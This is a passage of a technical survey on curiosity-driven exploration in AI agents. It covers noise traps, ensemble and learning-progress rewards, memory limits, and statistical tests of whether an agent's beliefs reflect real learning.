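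### Three-network ensembles in a 3D room

Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, tested disagreement in a simulated room. A robot stands in the middle and can only turn. There are spheres in the four corners, and the robot can see at most one corner at a time. Some spheres stand still or move back and forth. "Noise" spheres keep picking a new random direction. The most complex ones imitate living things by chasing each other, reaching for objects, copying another sphere's path or playing peekaboo with the robot. Each of these four behaviours has a deterministic version and a partly random one.

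In the Noise world, three corners contained noise spheres and the fourth contained spheres showing one of the eight behaviours. Kim and colleagues measured accuracy as the inverse of the world model's final error on test cases for that behaviour, and compared it with the accuracy of a robot that turned at random. A robot rewarded for disagreement among three networks reached 0.76 times the random robot's accuracy. With seven of the eight behaviours it also fixated on noise, meaning that its ratio of attention to the lifelike spheres to attention to the others was more than two standard deviations below the random robot's. Kim and colleagues observed that the three networks did not converge to a single average prediction for the noise spheres.

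They proposed a form of learning progress called γ-Progress. The robot keeps two copies of its world model, a current one and an old one. After each training step, the program updates the old copy:

old weights ← γ × old weights + (1 − γ) × current weights

With γ = 0.9995, the old copy is a running average of the model's versions, in which the latest 1,400 or so have half the weight. The reward is the old copy's error on what the robot has just seen, minus the current model's error, so it is high where training has recently improved the predictions. In the Noise world, the robot's accuracy was on average 13.79 times that of the random robot, with a standard error of 5.29, and the robot never fixated on noise. A version that compared the current model with the one from a single step earlier reached 2.46 times the random robot's accuracy, because those two models were often too similar for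 the difference to guide the robot.

The accuracy results come from the best five of ten runs. Kim and colleagues also simplified the robot's task by giving it the coordinates of the visible spheres instead of images. They divided its world model into separate networks, one for each group of spheres that affect each other, and specified the groups themselves. They had first tried a single network for all the spheres but abandoned it because it didn't work. In a later comparison on fixed data, the single network still predicted significantly worse than the divided model. γ-Progress therefore succeeded with a model whose structure already matched the room. Kim and colleagues did not report how γ-Progress would have guided a robot with the single network.

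### Ensembles that left the noise alone

Disagreement fails in this room, but it doesn't fail everywhere. Joseph and colleagues tested two ensemble rewards, an older one called Plan2Explore and their own, in small grid worlds with doors, keys and obstacles. In the noisy versions, some actions set off a random distraction. Agents with either ensemble reward kept completing the tasks throughout training, while the success rates of agents with other rewards dropped to near zero.

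Hou and colleagues found that noise had an intermediate effect. They divided the possible positions and speeds of a simulated car in a valley into 100 regions and counted how many each agent visited. Without noise, an agent rewarded for disagreement visited 91% of them. When it had an extra action that replaced its observation with random numbers, it visited 61%, about a third fewer, but this was still the second-best result of seven methods.

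Several differences might explain why the ensembles in the 3D room did worse. They had only three members, and they predicted several steps ahead from a partial view. The ensembles in the grid worlds predicted the next state in a compressed form that another network had learned. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

Joseph and colleagues' reward also has a weakness, because it uses one noise level for everything. It adds the estimated noise variance to the disagreement and takes the logarithm, so disagreements much smaller than the noise add little to the reward. The noise estimate comes from the model's errors over all its training data, so a noisy screen that raises it would make everything else less attractive to the agent, even if the screen itself didn't attract it. For example, if the disagreement about a quiet part of the world is 0.1 and the noise estimate is also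 0.1, the reward is one bit above its minimum. If the screen raises the estimate to 1, the same disagreement adds only 0.14 bits.

### Networks that agree and are all wrong

Networks can also agree on inaccurate predictions. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, trained three networks to predict how a T-shaped block moves when a simulated robot pushes it. They then changed the simulation without retraining the networks. When they made the floor slippery, so that the block kept sliding after each push, the error in the block's predicted position rose to 2.79 times its former level, while disagreement among the networks fell to 0.77 times its former level. A change in the lighting, which did not affect the block's movement, raised disagreement by 13%.

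The networks received three frames of video, which showed the block's motion. To test whether this motion mattered, Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the current one. On the slippery floor, this changed the prediction error of a fully trained version of the model by less than 3%. In the training data, the block had moved only while the robot was pushing it, and the friction had always been the same. The current frame and the robot's action were therefore almost enough to predict the next frame, and learning to use the block's speed would barely have improved the networks' predictions during training.

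A larger network might not have helped, since this architecture could already have computed the motion. Khan and Šiljak also doubt that a more varied ensemble would help, because all its members would still lack the same information. They point out that whatever a model cannot identify from its inputs behaves like irreducible noise for that model. The members of an ensemble may still agree in their predictions of it. An agent that explored by seeking disagreement would have less reason to visit the slippery floor than the normal one, although it would have more to learn there.

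Khan and Šiljak did not test random transitions, and they trained their three networks for only about 5% as many steps as the published model. However, their results are ratios between matched runs, so the overall level of disagreement matters less.

### Progress against an earlier version

Hou and colleagues' own method, Learning Progress Monitoring, uses two networks. One is the world model. The other, the error model, predicts how wrong the previous version of the world model would have been. The method repeats four steps:

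1. The agent acts, and the program computes the logarithm of the world model's squared error on the new observation.
2. The error model looks at the situation and the action, and predicts the same quantity for the previous version of the world model.
3. The reward is the predicted old value minus the current one.
4. After a fixed number of actions, both networks train on the stored data.

If the program kept the old world model and compared it with the new one on a single observation, the reward would fluctuate and could be negative even when the agent had learned something. The error model avoids this by predicting an average.

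Hou and colleagues present a theorem relating this reward to information gain. They assume that the noise follows a bell curve with the same variance everywhere, and that the probability of the data under a hypothesis depends only on the hypothesis's mean squared error. The reward is then at least the information gain divided by a constant. Under one further condition, the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero.

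They conclude that the reward is a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the theorem gives only a lower limit on that gain. Suppose the agent gives 99% probability to one hypothesis and 1% to another, and the data then rule out the second. The information gain is 0.0145 bits however badly the second hypothesis did. But the reward in the theorem is about ten times as large if the second hypothesis's squared error was a thousand times the first's than if it was only twice the first's. So a higher reward doesn't necessarily mean a higher information gain. The theorem also concerns the agent's own information gain, which doesn't tend to zero for tied hypotheses such as 1/4 and 3/4, even when the world is pure noise.

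The experiments break the assumption of equal noise, since the noise appears only in certain places or after certain actions. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the theory is hard to extend to such cases and rely on the experimental results instead. In the simplest test, one handwritten digit was always followed by itself and another by a random digit. The rewards for both transitions fell to zero after about 150 training steps. A method that estimates the noise directly took about 400 steps and temporarily gave the two transitions different rewards.

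In a 3D maze with 2,176 positions, their agent visited 1,434 when one wall showed random pixels and 1,340 when standing idle brought up a random photograph. Both counts were higher than any rival's. With the car in the valley, it visited 67% of the regions under noise, against 61% for the ensemble. That difference is well within the spread of the five runs, and without noise the ensemble was clearly ahead. Each test used a single size of world model, so we can't tell from them what happens when the network is too small for the learnable part of the world.

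### Learning the noise floor

*Curiosity-Critic* takes a more direct approach by rewarding the agent with the current prediction error minus the error that would remain after training, called the noise floor. For pure noise, the two errors eventually become equal, so the reward falls to zero. Nobody knows the floor in advance, so a second, smaller network (the critic) estimates it. After each observation, the world model takes one training step, and the program measures the model's error on the same observation again. The critic learns to predict this second error.

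The test used the grid with 450 learnable cells and 450 random ones. The table gives the world model's final error on the learnable cells, averaged over five runs, and how much of the last 5,000 steps the agent spent among them.

| Agent's reward | Final error on learnable cells | Time among learnable cells |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error above the true noise floor | 1.736 | 95.3% |
| Error above a floor learned by a network | 1.858 | 70.9% |
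| Error above a floor stored in a table | 1.912 | 32.0% |
| Novelty of the position | 2.220 | 52.8% |
| None (random movement) | 2.348 | 42.6% |
| Fall in error after one training step | 2.939 | 32.2% |
| Rarity of visits to the cell | 5.588 | 58.7% |
| Novelty of the image | 6.842 | 1.3% |
| Prediction error | 7.114 | about 0% |

(The two novelty rewards use random network distillation, in which a network learns to copy the outputs of a fixed random network and does badly on unfamiliar inputs.)

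The learned floor did better than every other reward except the true floor, which an agent would not normally know. The critic's estimate for the random cells came within 5% of the true value after 400 of the 35,000 steps. But these cells are unusually easy for a critic, because the best prediction for a pixel that is 0 or 1 at random is 1/2, which is always wrong by 1/2. Once the world model has learned the averages, the total error is therefore almost the same on every visit. With most other kinds of noise, the error would vary from visit to visit. The program sets negative rewards to zero, so visits with above-average error would still produce a reward even if the estimate of the floor were perfect. If the errors follow a bell curve, this reward would average about 0.4 of their standard deviation per visit.

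The critic also learns from errors on data that the world model has just trained on. Training on a random observation brings the prediction closer to that observation, so the error on it falls even though the next prediction is no better. The effect is easy to calculate for a simple learner with a step size of 0.1. The table gives its average reward on pure noise with a variance of 1, using squared errors.

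| What the reward compares | Average reward per step |
| --- | --- |
| Predictions of learners trained on separate samples | 0.05 |
| Error before and after training, on the same observation | 0.20 |
| Errors of the previous and the current version, on a new observation | 0 |
| Errors of a long-run average of old versions and the current version, on a new observation | −0.05 |

The second row is the one-step reward that did worse than moving at random in the grid. Adding a critic that has learned the average error after training doesn't change the average reward on noise, and mainly makes the reward vary less. The third row corresponds to Learning Progress Monitoring without its logarithm. The last row corresponds to γ-Progress, which would slightly discourage this learner from watching noise, because averaging many old versions of the learner cancels some of their random variation. All four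 rewards shrink to zero as the step size does.

*Curiosity-Critic* argues that when the world model is too small, the floor includes errors that a larger network could remove, and the reward steers the agent towards what its own network can still learn. The paper describes this as an efficient use of limited capacity. It may be, but the agent would then treat a pattern that a larger network could learn as noise. The experiments used only one size of world model, with 1,024 hidden units, so they did not test the claim. The argument also assumes that training eventually converges, but a network that has to forget old things to learn new ones may never converge.

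The grid results may show signs of forgetting. The agent that sought rarely visited cells spent more of its late training among the learnable cells than the randomly moving agent did, yet its final error was more than twice as high. Time among the learnable cells therefore can't fully explain the results. The world model trained on each observation only once, as it arrived. The difference may have arisen because training on some cells undid what the model had learned about others, to an extent that depended on the order of the visits.

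### Relearning what the agent has forgotten

Suppose an agent draws cards at random from a pack of 1,000. Each card has a name on the front and a fixed digit on the back, and the agent has to predict the digit from the name. There is no noise in the digits, but the agent can remember only the last 100 different cards it has seen.

Nine draws out of ten produce a card that the agent doesn't remember, and each of these has a surprisal of log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. The average surprisal therefore stays at about 3 bits per draw. But the agent knows each card just after drawing it, so a program that tests it on the same card again records an average of about 3 bits of progress. After 10,000 draws, the recorded progress totals about 30,000 bits, although the whole pack contains only 3,322. An agent with room for all the cards would make 3,322 bits of progress and then no more.

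A critic would not help here. It learns from the error just after training, which is zero for every card, so it would set the floor at zero and leave the reward unchanged. Learning Progress Monitoring would do better, because the previous and current versions of the model are equally bad at predicting the next card, so the average reward is zero.

Now suppose the cards come in ten boxes of 100, and the agent chooses which box to draw from. While it works on one box, its errors on new draws really fall, which counts as progress by every measure. By the time it finishes the tenth box, it has forgotten the first and can start again, so its total progress has no limit even though it never knows more than 100 cards at once.

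*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024), a paper about agents that never stop learning, gives a definition that fits this case. The paper limits how many bits of information about the past an agent's memory can contain. A world is non-stationary for an agent if new observations keep bringing information about the future that the agent's memory lacks. The same world can be stationary for an agent with unlimited memory, as the pack of cards is. The big world hypothesis is the view that the world is always too large for the agent to learn completely.

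Kumar and colleagues also prove that the long-run error caused by limited memory is the sum of two parts. One is forgetting, the loss of useful information the agent once had. The other, which they call implasticity, is the failure to store useful information from a new observation. The card-drawing agent that always stores the latest card suffers from forgetting. If it instead kept the first 100 cards and ignored the rest, it would suffer from implasticity. Its surprisal would be the same 3 bits per draw, but it would record no progress. Kumar and colleagues mention such cases, where everything in the past is equally useful and replacing old information with new brings no benefit, but regard them as unrealistic. They argue that in most large worlds an agent with limited memory does best if it keeps learning, so continued learning is not in itself a fault.

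Their paper has no curious agents, so the claim that relearning would attract an agent rewarded for progress is an inference from their definitions, and the boxes of cards only illustrate it. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. It defines a reward called interactivity, which is close to learning progress. The program makes two copies of the agent's predictor, freezes one and lets the other keep learning. The reward is the frozen copy's total error over the next stretch of time, minus the learning copy's.

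Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises this reward is limited by its capacity and does worse than it could if it stops learning. They then tested agents that observed only their own actions, so the only thing to learn was what they would do next. Each agent's predictor could represent only linear relationships. One type of agent learned to move in a slowly changing wave. A fixed linear predictor could follow this wave only briefly, so the agent's predictor had to keep adjusting. The agent therefore kept making learning progress from its own behaviour, and agents of this type with larger networks sustained more progress. Another type, with a nonlinear network, failed to produce any predictable pattern, and its reward collapsed.

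Lewandowski and colleagues consider this a useful way to test whether a learning program can keep adapting, and they suggest that interactivity could also serve as a reward for exploration. Their experiment also shows a risk in that use, because the agent made real progress by the program's own measure but learned nothing about anything outside itself. Nobody has yet shown how strongly such a reward would compete with discoveries in an ordinary environment.

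### When a pattern is too hard to find

A simple rule can fully determine a world that is still too complicated for a given network to predict. Kumar and colleagues demonstrated this with Rule 110, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. They showed a network 16 cells from a row of 32 and had it predict those cells up to 16 steps ahead. For the longer predictions, doubling the network's capacity roughly halved its error, so some of the smaller network's error came from patterns that the larger one could learn.

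No practical network can learn certain patterns. A pseudorandom generator is a program that turns a short random seed into a much longer string of bits. If the generator is strong, no efficient program can tell its output from coin flips or predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing. Strong generators exist if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, an assumption that modern cryptography also relies on.

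Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use this to separate what an observer can learn from what will always look random to it. Among all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within a given computing time, they choose the one with the smallest sum of its length in bits and the average surprisal of the data under its predictions. The program's length is the epiplexity of the data, which measures the structure that an observer with that much time can extract. The average surprisal under that program is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random.

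For real coin flips, the best program only has to give every outcome the same probability, so it is very short. The epiplexity is close to zero, and the entropy is one bit per flip. Finzi and colleagues prove that pseudorandom data look almost the same to any observer whose computing time is polynomial in the length of the data. The time-bounded entropy is nearly one bit per bit of data, and the epiplexity is at most a small constant plus a negligible amount. The ordinary entropy, however, is just the length of the seed, because the seed determines everything else.

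Their simplest estimate of epiplexity is the area between a network's training curve and its final loss, summed over new data. On noise the curve soon flattens, so the area is small. *Curiosity-Critic* sums nearly the same quantity when it rewards error above a final level, though its agent chooses the data and may return to what it has forgotten.

What counts as noise therefore depends on the learner. The random screens in simulated experiments normally come from pseudorandom generators, so an observer with unlimited computing time could learn to predict them. For example, suppose a screen shows one pseudorandom bit per frame, and an ideal Bayesian agent knows the generator but not its 256-bit seed. Each frame rules out about half of the remaining seeds, which gives the agent about one bit of information about the seed. After roughly 256 frames, the agent knows the seed, can predict every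 later frame and has nothing more to learn.

A real agent with the same hypotheses could not do this. It would have a record of every frame, but no efficient way to work out which seeds fit. If its beliefs about the seed never narrow, every new frame seems to offer a full bit of information. The agent would then stay in front of the screen, even though the problem is realizable. An agent that could only believe the bits were coin flips would predict them just as well but would leave at once.

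## Tests that separate real from apparent learning

An agent that keeps recording information gain may be learning slowly, or noise may be moving its beliefs back and forth. Its expected information gain can't distinguish the two cases, because the agent calculates it from the same hypotheses that may be wrong. The agent or its overseer can instead check how far the beliefs have moved, whether predictions are as accurate as the agent expects, and whether they improve on new data. An agent that watches a fair coin but considers only 1/4 and 3/4 as the probability of heads fails all of these checks, though some take far longer than others. Agents with other wrong model classes can pass some of them.

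### How far beliefs may move

Let p be the agent's belief in the hypothesis 3/4, and p′ its belief after the next flip. If the agent expected p′ to be higher than p, it should already have raised p. Averaged over the agent's own predictions, p′ therefore equals p, and so

average of (p′ − p)² = average of p′² − p²

average fall in p(1 − p) = (p − p²) − (p − average of p′²) = average of p′² − p²

For a Bayesian agent whose model is right, the expected squared change in a belief p equals the expected fall in p(1 − p) at every step, so the expected totals are equal too. Since p(1 − p) is never negative and is highest at even odds, where it is 0.25, the squared changes add up to at most 0.25 on average, however long the agent watches. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) used this identity to build tests that need only a record of the beliefs.

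On the fair coin, the sum for the hypotheses 1/4 and 3/4 averages 1.29 after 100 flips and 14.2 after 10,000. Markov's inequality turns such a sum into a p-value. If a quantity is never negative and averages at most 0.25, the chance that it reaches 5 is at most 5%. Dividing 0.25 by these averages gives p-values of about 0.19 after 100 flips and 0.018 after 10,000. The average sum reaches 5 after about 1,300 flips, but half of all runs take more than about 1,700.

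An overseer can check the sum after every flip without raising the rate of false alarms. After each flip, the overseer adds the current p(1 − p) to the movement so far and divides by 0.25. The result starts at 1. If the model is right, the result's expected change is always zero, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. This bound comes from Ville's inequality, which *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes as a version of Markov's inequality that holds at all times at once. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) compares this to gambling, where the chance of ever doubling one's money in a series of fair bets is at most one half.

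The test is slow because the cutoff of 5 allows for the worst possible pattern of evidence. Augenblick and Rabin lowered it to 2.69, and then to about 2.07 with a longer proof. An overseer who knows the agent's hypotheses can find a much lower cutoff by simulation. Augenblick and Rabin simulated an agent whose evidence points the right way three times in four, which is what an agent with the hypotheses 1/4 and 3/4 believes about its coin. Only 5% of the runs moved more than 0.653 in total, and 0.2% reached 1.31. On the fair coin, the average sum passes 0.653 after about 30 flips.

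Even this test may fail to detect an agent that leaves early. If the agent leaves as soon as its odds reach 81 to 1, its beliefs will have moved by 0.56 on average.

The test responds to beliefs that keep returning towards even odds, so it misses an agent that settles on something false. For example, with the hypotheses 3/4 and 9/10, the sum on a fair coin averages only 0.11. A failed test also doesn't prove that the hypotheses are wrong, because the agent may be updating badly. In another of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, a forgetful agent raised its previous odds to the power 0.85 before each update, and its beliefs moved 66% more than its uncertainty fell. More than 3,000 people forecasting geopolitical events also moved their beliefs too much, by about 20%. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) that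 people overreact to weak evidence but underreact to strong evidence.

The identity also holds for other measures of movement. If an agent already records its information gain, that can serve as the movement, with entropy as the uncertainty. The agent with 1/4 and 3/4 starts with one bit of uncertainty, so a total gain of 20 bits is enough to reject its model at the 5% level. The average total reaches 20 bits after about 1,100 flips. For a measured quantity, the expected squared movement of the estimate equals the fall in its variance. If an instrument has four times the noise variance that the agent assumes, the expected squared movement is four times too large.

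An agent that assumes drift needs a different limit, since its estimate should keep moving. If the agent believes the tank's temperature is drifting, each reading raises the allowed movement by the assumed drift variance q. The test can instead track the agent's belief about the temperature at one fixed minute, which must settle even if the temperature drifts.

### Beliefs that an overseer has to estimate

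A language model that chooses experiments has no list of hypotheses with probabilities attached, so an overseer has to estimate its beliefs from what it writes. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) had a second model read each reasoning trace and estimate the probability it gave to a claim at the start and at the end. They then tested whether the starting probability predicted the change, which it should not do for a Bayesian. In forecasting, debates about values and reviews of academic papers, probabilities that started high tended to rise further, and those that started low tended to fall further. Models that showed this pattern more strongly also made less accurate forecasts.

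Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, found the opposite when models received real data. They had GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.6 and three other models choose experiments in simulated searches for better proteins, catalysts and reaction conditions. A judge model estimated how strongly each model believed that a given ingredient belonged to the best candidate. All five models' beliefs shifted more than their uncertainty fell, and the first update was about three times as large as later ones.

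Errors in the estimates could produce the same result. If each estimate has an independent error with variance σ², the errors add 2σ² to the squared movement at every step, which makes a rational agent seem to overreact. Akke and colleagues corrected for this by estimating the size of the error from the product of successive changes, which share one error with opposite signs. They tested the correction on a simulated Bayesian agent whose beliefs they had blurred. The excess movement was 0.024 per step before the correction and −0.001 after it, which is indistinguishable from zero.

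The correction assumes that only errors make successive changes reverse each other. Changes in belief about the fair coin also tend to reverse each other, but for the hypotheses 1/4 and 3/4 the correction would remove only about a tenth of the excess. Estimation errors can't explain He and colleagues' result either, because such errors bias that test towards overreaction. Neither study shows whether the models had the wrong hypotheses or weighed the evidence badly.

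### Expected and actual loss

When the agent is nearly sure of 3/4, it expects an average loss (surprisal) of 0.81 bits per flip. But a fair coin lands tails half the time, so the agent actually suffers 1.21 bits. Wilkerson and Smith (2019), in *Bayesian Diagnostics for Chain Event Graphs*, describe a standard way to judge such a gap:

Z = (total actual loss − total expected loss) / √(total variance the model expects in the loss)

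If the model could have produced the data, Z follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 once there are enough observations. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) draws on a theorem of this kind that Seillier-Moiseiwitsch and Dawid published in 1993. By a common rule of thumb, a model is suspect if Z is above 1.96 or below -1.96. This threshold is for a single check at a time chosen in advance, and someone who checks after every flip will eventually see a false alarm.

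For the agent that is nearly sure of 3/4, the loss averages 0.40 bits per flip more than the agent expects, and the expected standard deviation is 0.69 bits. Z therefore reaches 2 after about 12 flips. An agent that starts at even odds takes about 23 flips, because its first predictions are nearly right. This check also detects the agent that settled on 3/4 over 9/10, which the movement test missed.

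It can also show where a model fails. Wilkerson and Smith applied it to a model of childhood illness in New Zealand, with four variables for each household. Z was 2.95 for the number of stressful life events and within the normal range for the other three. Computing Z separately for each type of household showed that the model fitted households with low social and economic status particularly badly.

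However, a prediction of 1/2 gives a log loss of one bit whatever the outcome. An agent that is certain a coin is fair would therefore pass the test even if the coin landed heads every time.

The agent whose hypotheses are all the possible sequences of flips also passes. It expects one bit of loss per flip and incurs exactly that, although it records one bit of information gain each time. It passes the movement test too. Its belief that the tenth flip will be heads stays at 1/2 until that flip, then jumps to 0 or 1, and the squared change of 0.25 equals the uncertainty that the flip removed. No test that compares this agent's predictions with its observations can detect the problem, because the predictions are perfect.

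A wrong assumption of drift is nearly as hard to catch. If the tank's temperature is constant but the agent assumes enough drift for a step size of 0.1, its loss is 0.04 bits per reading lower than it expects. Z would take about 2,900 readings to reach −2. An agent that compared this drift model with a constant-temperature model reached odds of 99 to 1 in favor of the constant temperature after about 240 readings. Testing a model against a good rival can be much faster than testing it alone, but this requires someone to think of the rival.

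A model can also pass a test of one-step prediction but fail when it plans further ahead. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared language models' expected loss on their own continuations of a text with their actual loss on human text. The expected loss was too high, and the gap grew with the length of the continuations because the models built on their own small errors. On ordinary text, the largest models, with about 70 billion parameters, did little better than small ones. An agent that generates long sequences of predicted observations could overestimate its uncertainty about distant steps in the same way, although the paper did not test information-seeking agents.

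### Improvement on new data

The most direct check is whether the changes in belief have improved predictions. Each new observation can serve as held-out data until the agent trains on it. γ-Progress and the reward of Hou and colleagues already rely on such comparisons.

The agent whose hypotheses are 1/4 and 3/4 first predicts 1/2, so its loss on new flips starts at 1.00 bits. Its average loss rises to 1.12 after 10 flips, 1.18 after 100 and 1.20 after 10,000. Once the agent is nearly sure of one hypothesis, about 60 held-out flips are enough to show that its predictions are worse than at the start. The table compares this agent with three others that watch the same fair coin.

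| Agent's hypotheses | Belief movement | Expected and actual loss after many flips (bits) | Loss on new flips, from start to end (bits) | Does information gain continue? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/4 and 3/4 | Far too large | 0.81 and 1.21 | 1.00 to 1.21 | Yes |
| 3/4 and 9/10 | Within the limit | 0.81 and 1.21 | 1.40 to 1.21 | No |
| Every possible sequence | Within the limit | 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.00 to 1.00 | Yes |
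| 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 | Within the limit | 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.00 to 1.00 | No |

The second agent's predictions improve even though both of its hypotheses are wrong. The last agent's model class contains the truth, but its predictions don't improve, because the first one happened to be right. So we can't tell whether a model is correct just from whether its predictions improve. The warning sign is information gain that continues without any improvement in predictions, as in the first and third rows.

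This check is slow when the real improvements are small. Suppose an agent really is learning, having started by treating every bias of the coin as equally likely. Between flips 100 and 200, its loss on new flips falls by only about 0.004 bits, and confirming the difference would take roughly 3,000 held-out flips. An overseer who demanded visible progress after every hundred flips would stop the agent too soon.

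The new data also have to come from situations where the model's accuracy matters. Tests on the normal floor would not have revealed how badly Khan and Šiljak's networks predicted how a block would slide on the slippery floor.

### What a failed test leaves open

Suppose the coin alternates between heads and tails. For the agent whose hypotheses are 1/4 and 3/4, the odds go from 1:1 to 3:1 and back. It loses 1 bit on each head and 1.415 bits on each tail, an average of 1.21 bits per flip, which is the same as its long-run loss on a fair coin. Its beliefs also move too much, with squared changes that sum to 5 after 80 flips, and its predictions don't improve. The agent fails every check on this perfectly predictable coin, just as it does on the fair coin, which is pure noise.

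A failed test shows that something is wrong with the model or the way it updates, but not whether the part it fails to predict is irreducible noise or a pattern outside the model class. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (2022) proposes training a second model on separate data and using its loss to estimate what can't be learned. But if the second model has the same hypotheses as the first, it will also have a loss of 1.21 bits on both coins, and the estimate will treat the alternating coin as noise.

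Both coins have low epiplexity, as Finzi and colleagues measure it, because a short program describes either coin as well as any program can. They differ in how much unpredictability remains under the best program, which is one bit per flip for the fair coin and almost none for the alternating one. The agent has to search beyond its own hypotheses to discover this difference. Failing to find a pattern doesn't prove that a source is random, because the search would also fail on the output of a strong pseudorandom generator.

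An agent can also fail a test when the true process is in its model class but has a low prior. The agent that gives the fair coin a prior of one in a million needs only more data, and it typically finds the truth after about 125 flips. But by then its beliefs will usually have moved by more than 1 in total, which is enough to fail a test with a simulated cutoff.

With enough data, even a harmless error will make a model fail the test. If an agent is sure that the probability of heads is 0.75 when it is really 0.76, the absolute value of Z exceeds 2 after about 7,500 flips, though the error raises the agent's expected log loss by less than 0.0004 bits per flip. Jewson points out that one can't rule out misspecification even for some very complex models. An agent that abandoned every source on which its model failed would eventually abandon almost every source.

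An agent that left as soon as Z passed 2 might also give up soonest on what is easiest to learn. On the alternating coin, Z is already 2.2 after six flips, while on the fair coin it takes about 23 flips to reach 2. The agent would therefore leave the predictable coin sooner than the random one, even though a single extra hypothesis would have let it predict every later flip. A failed test is a good reason to distrust the agent's forecasts of information gain, but before the agent leaves, it is worth checking whether its errors follow a pattern. On the alternating coin, the pattern would be obvious within a dozen flips.

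## Choosing experiments when the truth is not among the hypotheses

Statisticians who plan experiments, like curious agents, must choose which data to collect. A laboratory can analyze only so many blood samples or test reactions, so each one should be as informative as possible. In Bayesian experimental design, a program computes the expected information gain of every possible experiment and runs the one with the highest. It then updates its prior with the result and uses the posterior as the prior for the next choice. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, list uses in drug discovery, clinical trials, chemistry and psychology. They also point out that the method relies on its model both to choose the data and to interpret them. A wrong model can therefore lead to the wrong experiments as well as the wrong conclusions.

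### A coin and a real quantity

Suppose an agent can either flip the fair coin, for which it considers only heads probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4, or measure a fixed quantity with an instrument that it models correctly. It started with no opinion about the quantity, so after m measurements it expects ½ log₂(1 + 1/m) bits of information from the next one. The agent is greedy, meaning it always runs the experiment with the higher expected information gain at the next step.

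After one measurement, a second has an expected gain of 0.5 bits, more than the coin's 0.189. After four measurements, the expected gain from a fifth is only 0.161 bits, so the agent flips the coin. The flip moves the odds between the agent's two hypotheses about the coin to 3:1, which lowers the coin's expected gain to 0.143 bits, and the agent returns to measuring. Measuring doesn't change those odds, but each further measurement has a lower expected gain than the last, so the coin eventually has the higher expected gain again.

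| Coin's odds | Expected gain from the next flip (bits) | Measurements after which the coin wins again | Average number of flips so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1:1 | 0.189 | 4 | 0 |
| 3:1 | 0.143 | 5 | 1 |
| 9:1 | 0.070 | 10 | 4 |
| 27:1 | 0.027 | 27 | 9 |
| 81:1 | 0.0095 | 76 | 16 |
| 243:1 | 0.0032 | 223 | 25 |
| 729:1 | 0.0011 | 666 | 36 |

Each time the agent returns to the coin, it keeps flipping until the odds are three times as lopsided as when it arrived. It then stays away for about three times as many measurements as before. After a million measurements, it has flipped the coin 169 times on average. The expected gains from those flips total about 8.2 bits, compared with 10 bits from all the measurements after the first. Someone who read only the agent's record would think it had learned nearly as much from the coin as from the quantity.

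The coin takes up little of the agent's time, though. An agent that also considered 1/2 would still flip it a little over 100 times. The waste is much greater when a single experiment contains a lot of noise. Suppose the coin is replaced with the screen of a million random pixels, and the agent again considers only 1/4 and 3/4 for each pixel. It expects to gain 189,000 bits from the first frame, and after n frames the expected gain has fallen only in proportion to 1/√n. The greedy agent would watch about 300 billion frames before it measured the quantity a second time. If it had also considered 1/2 for each pixel, it would have measured the quantity again after a few hundred frames.

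### A seller whose beliefs go in circles

The coin behaves the same way whatever the agent does. In other problems, the agent's choice also affects which of its wrong hypotheses looks better. *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles* (Nyarko, 1991) gives the classic example, and *Active learning with a misspecified prior* (Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, 2017) describes how it works. A seller can charge a high price or a low one. Customers are very sensitive to price when it is high and not very sensitive when it is low. The seller doesn't know how sensitive they are, but believes their sensitivity is the same at every price. At the low price, the seller therefore concludes that customers hardly care about price, and raises it. At the high price, the seller finds that they care a great deal and lowers it again, so prices and beliefs go back and forth forever.

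Fudenberg and colleagues added a third price and asked how the result depends on the seller's patience. In simplified units, the prices are −1, 0 and 1. The seller considers two hypotheses, A and B, about the average profit at each price, and both are wrong.

| Price | Average profit if A is true | Average profit if B is true | Real average profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | −3 | 1 | −1.3 |
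| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | −3 | −1.3 |

A seller who believes A charges 1. The real profit at that price is −1.3, which is closer to B's prediction of −3 than to A's prediction of 1, so the evidence gradually shifts the seller's belief towards B. A seller who believes B charges −1, and at that price the evidence favours A. At a price of 0, both hypotheses predict the same profit, so the result doesn't help the seller choose between them.

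A short-sighted seller, which cares only about immediate profit, charges 0 if its belief in A is between 1/4 and 3/4, because it expects to lose money at either extreme price. Its beliefs then stop changing, so it charges 0 forever. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that this eventually happens with probability 1, so the short-sighted seller's beliefs converge. The beliefs of a sufficiently patient seller never converge. It never charges 0, because it expects a little more experimenting to reveal the right hypothesis, after which it could earn 1 indefinitely.

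The threshold is a discount rate of 6/σ², where σ measures the noise in the profits. At that rate, the seller looks ahead on average just far enough to expect about 1.9 bits of evidence for the true hypothesis.

Patience hurts the seller here. The patient seller always charges 1 or −1 and actually loses 1.3 per unit of time, while the short-sighted one ends up losing only 0.3. If A were true, the patient seller would find out and earn 1, while the short-sighted one might stay at 0. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that a patient enough agent ends up with the best action if the truth is one of its two hypotheses and the action it would choose under each is informative. They also prove that if an agent's beliefs converge at one level of patience, they converge at every lower level, whether its model is right or wrong.

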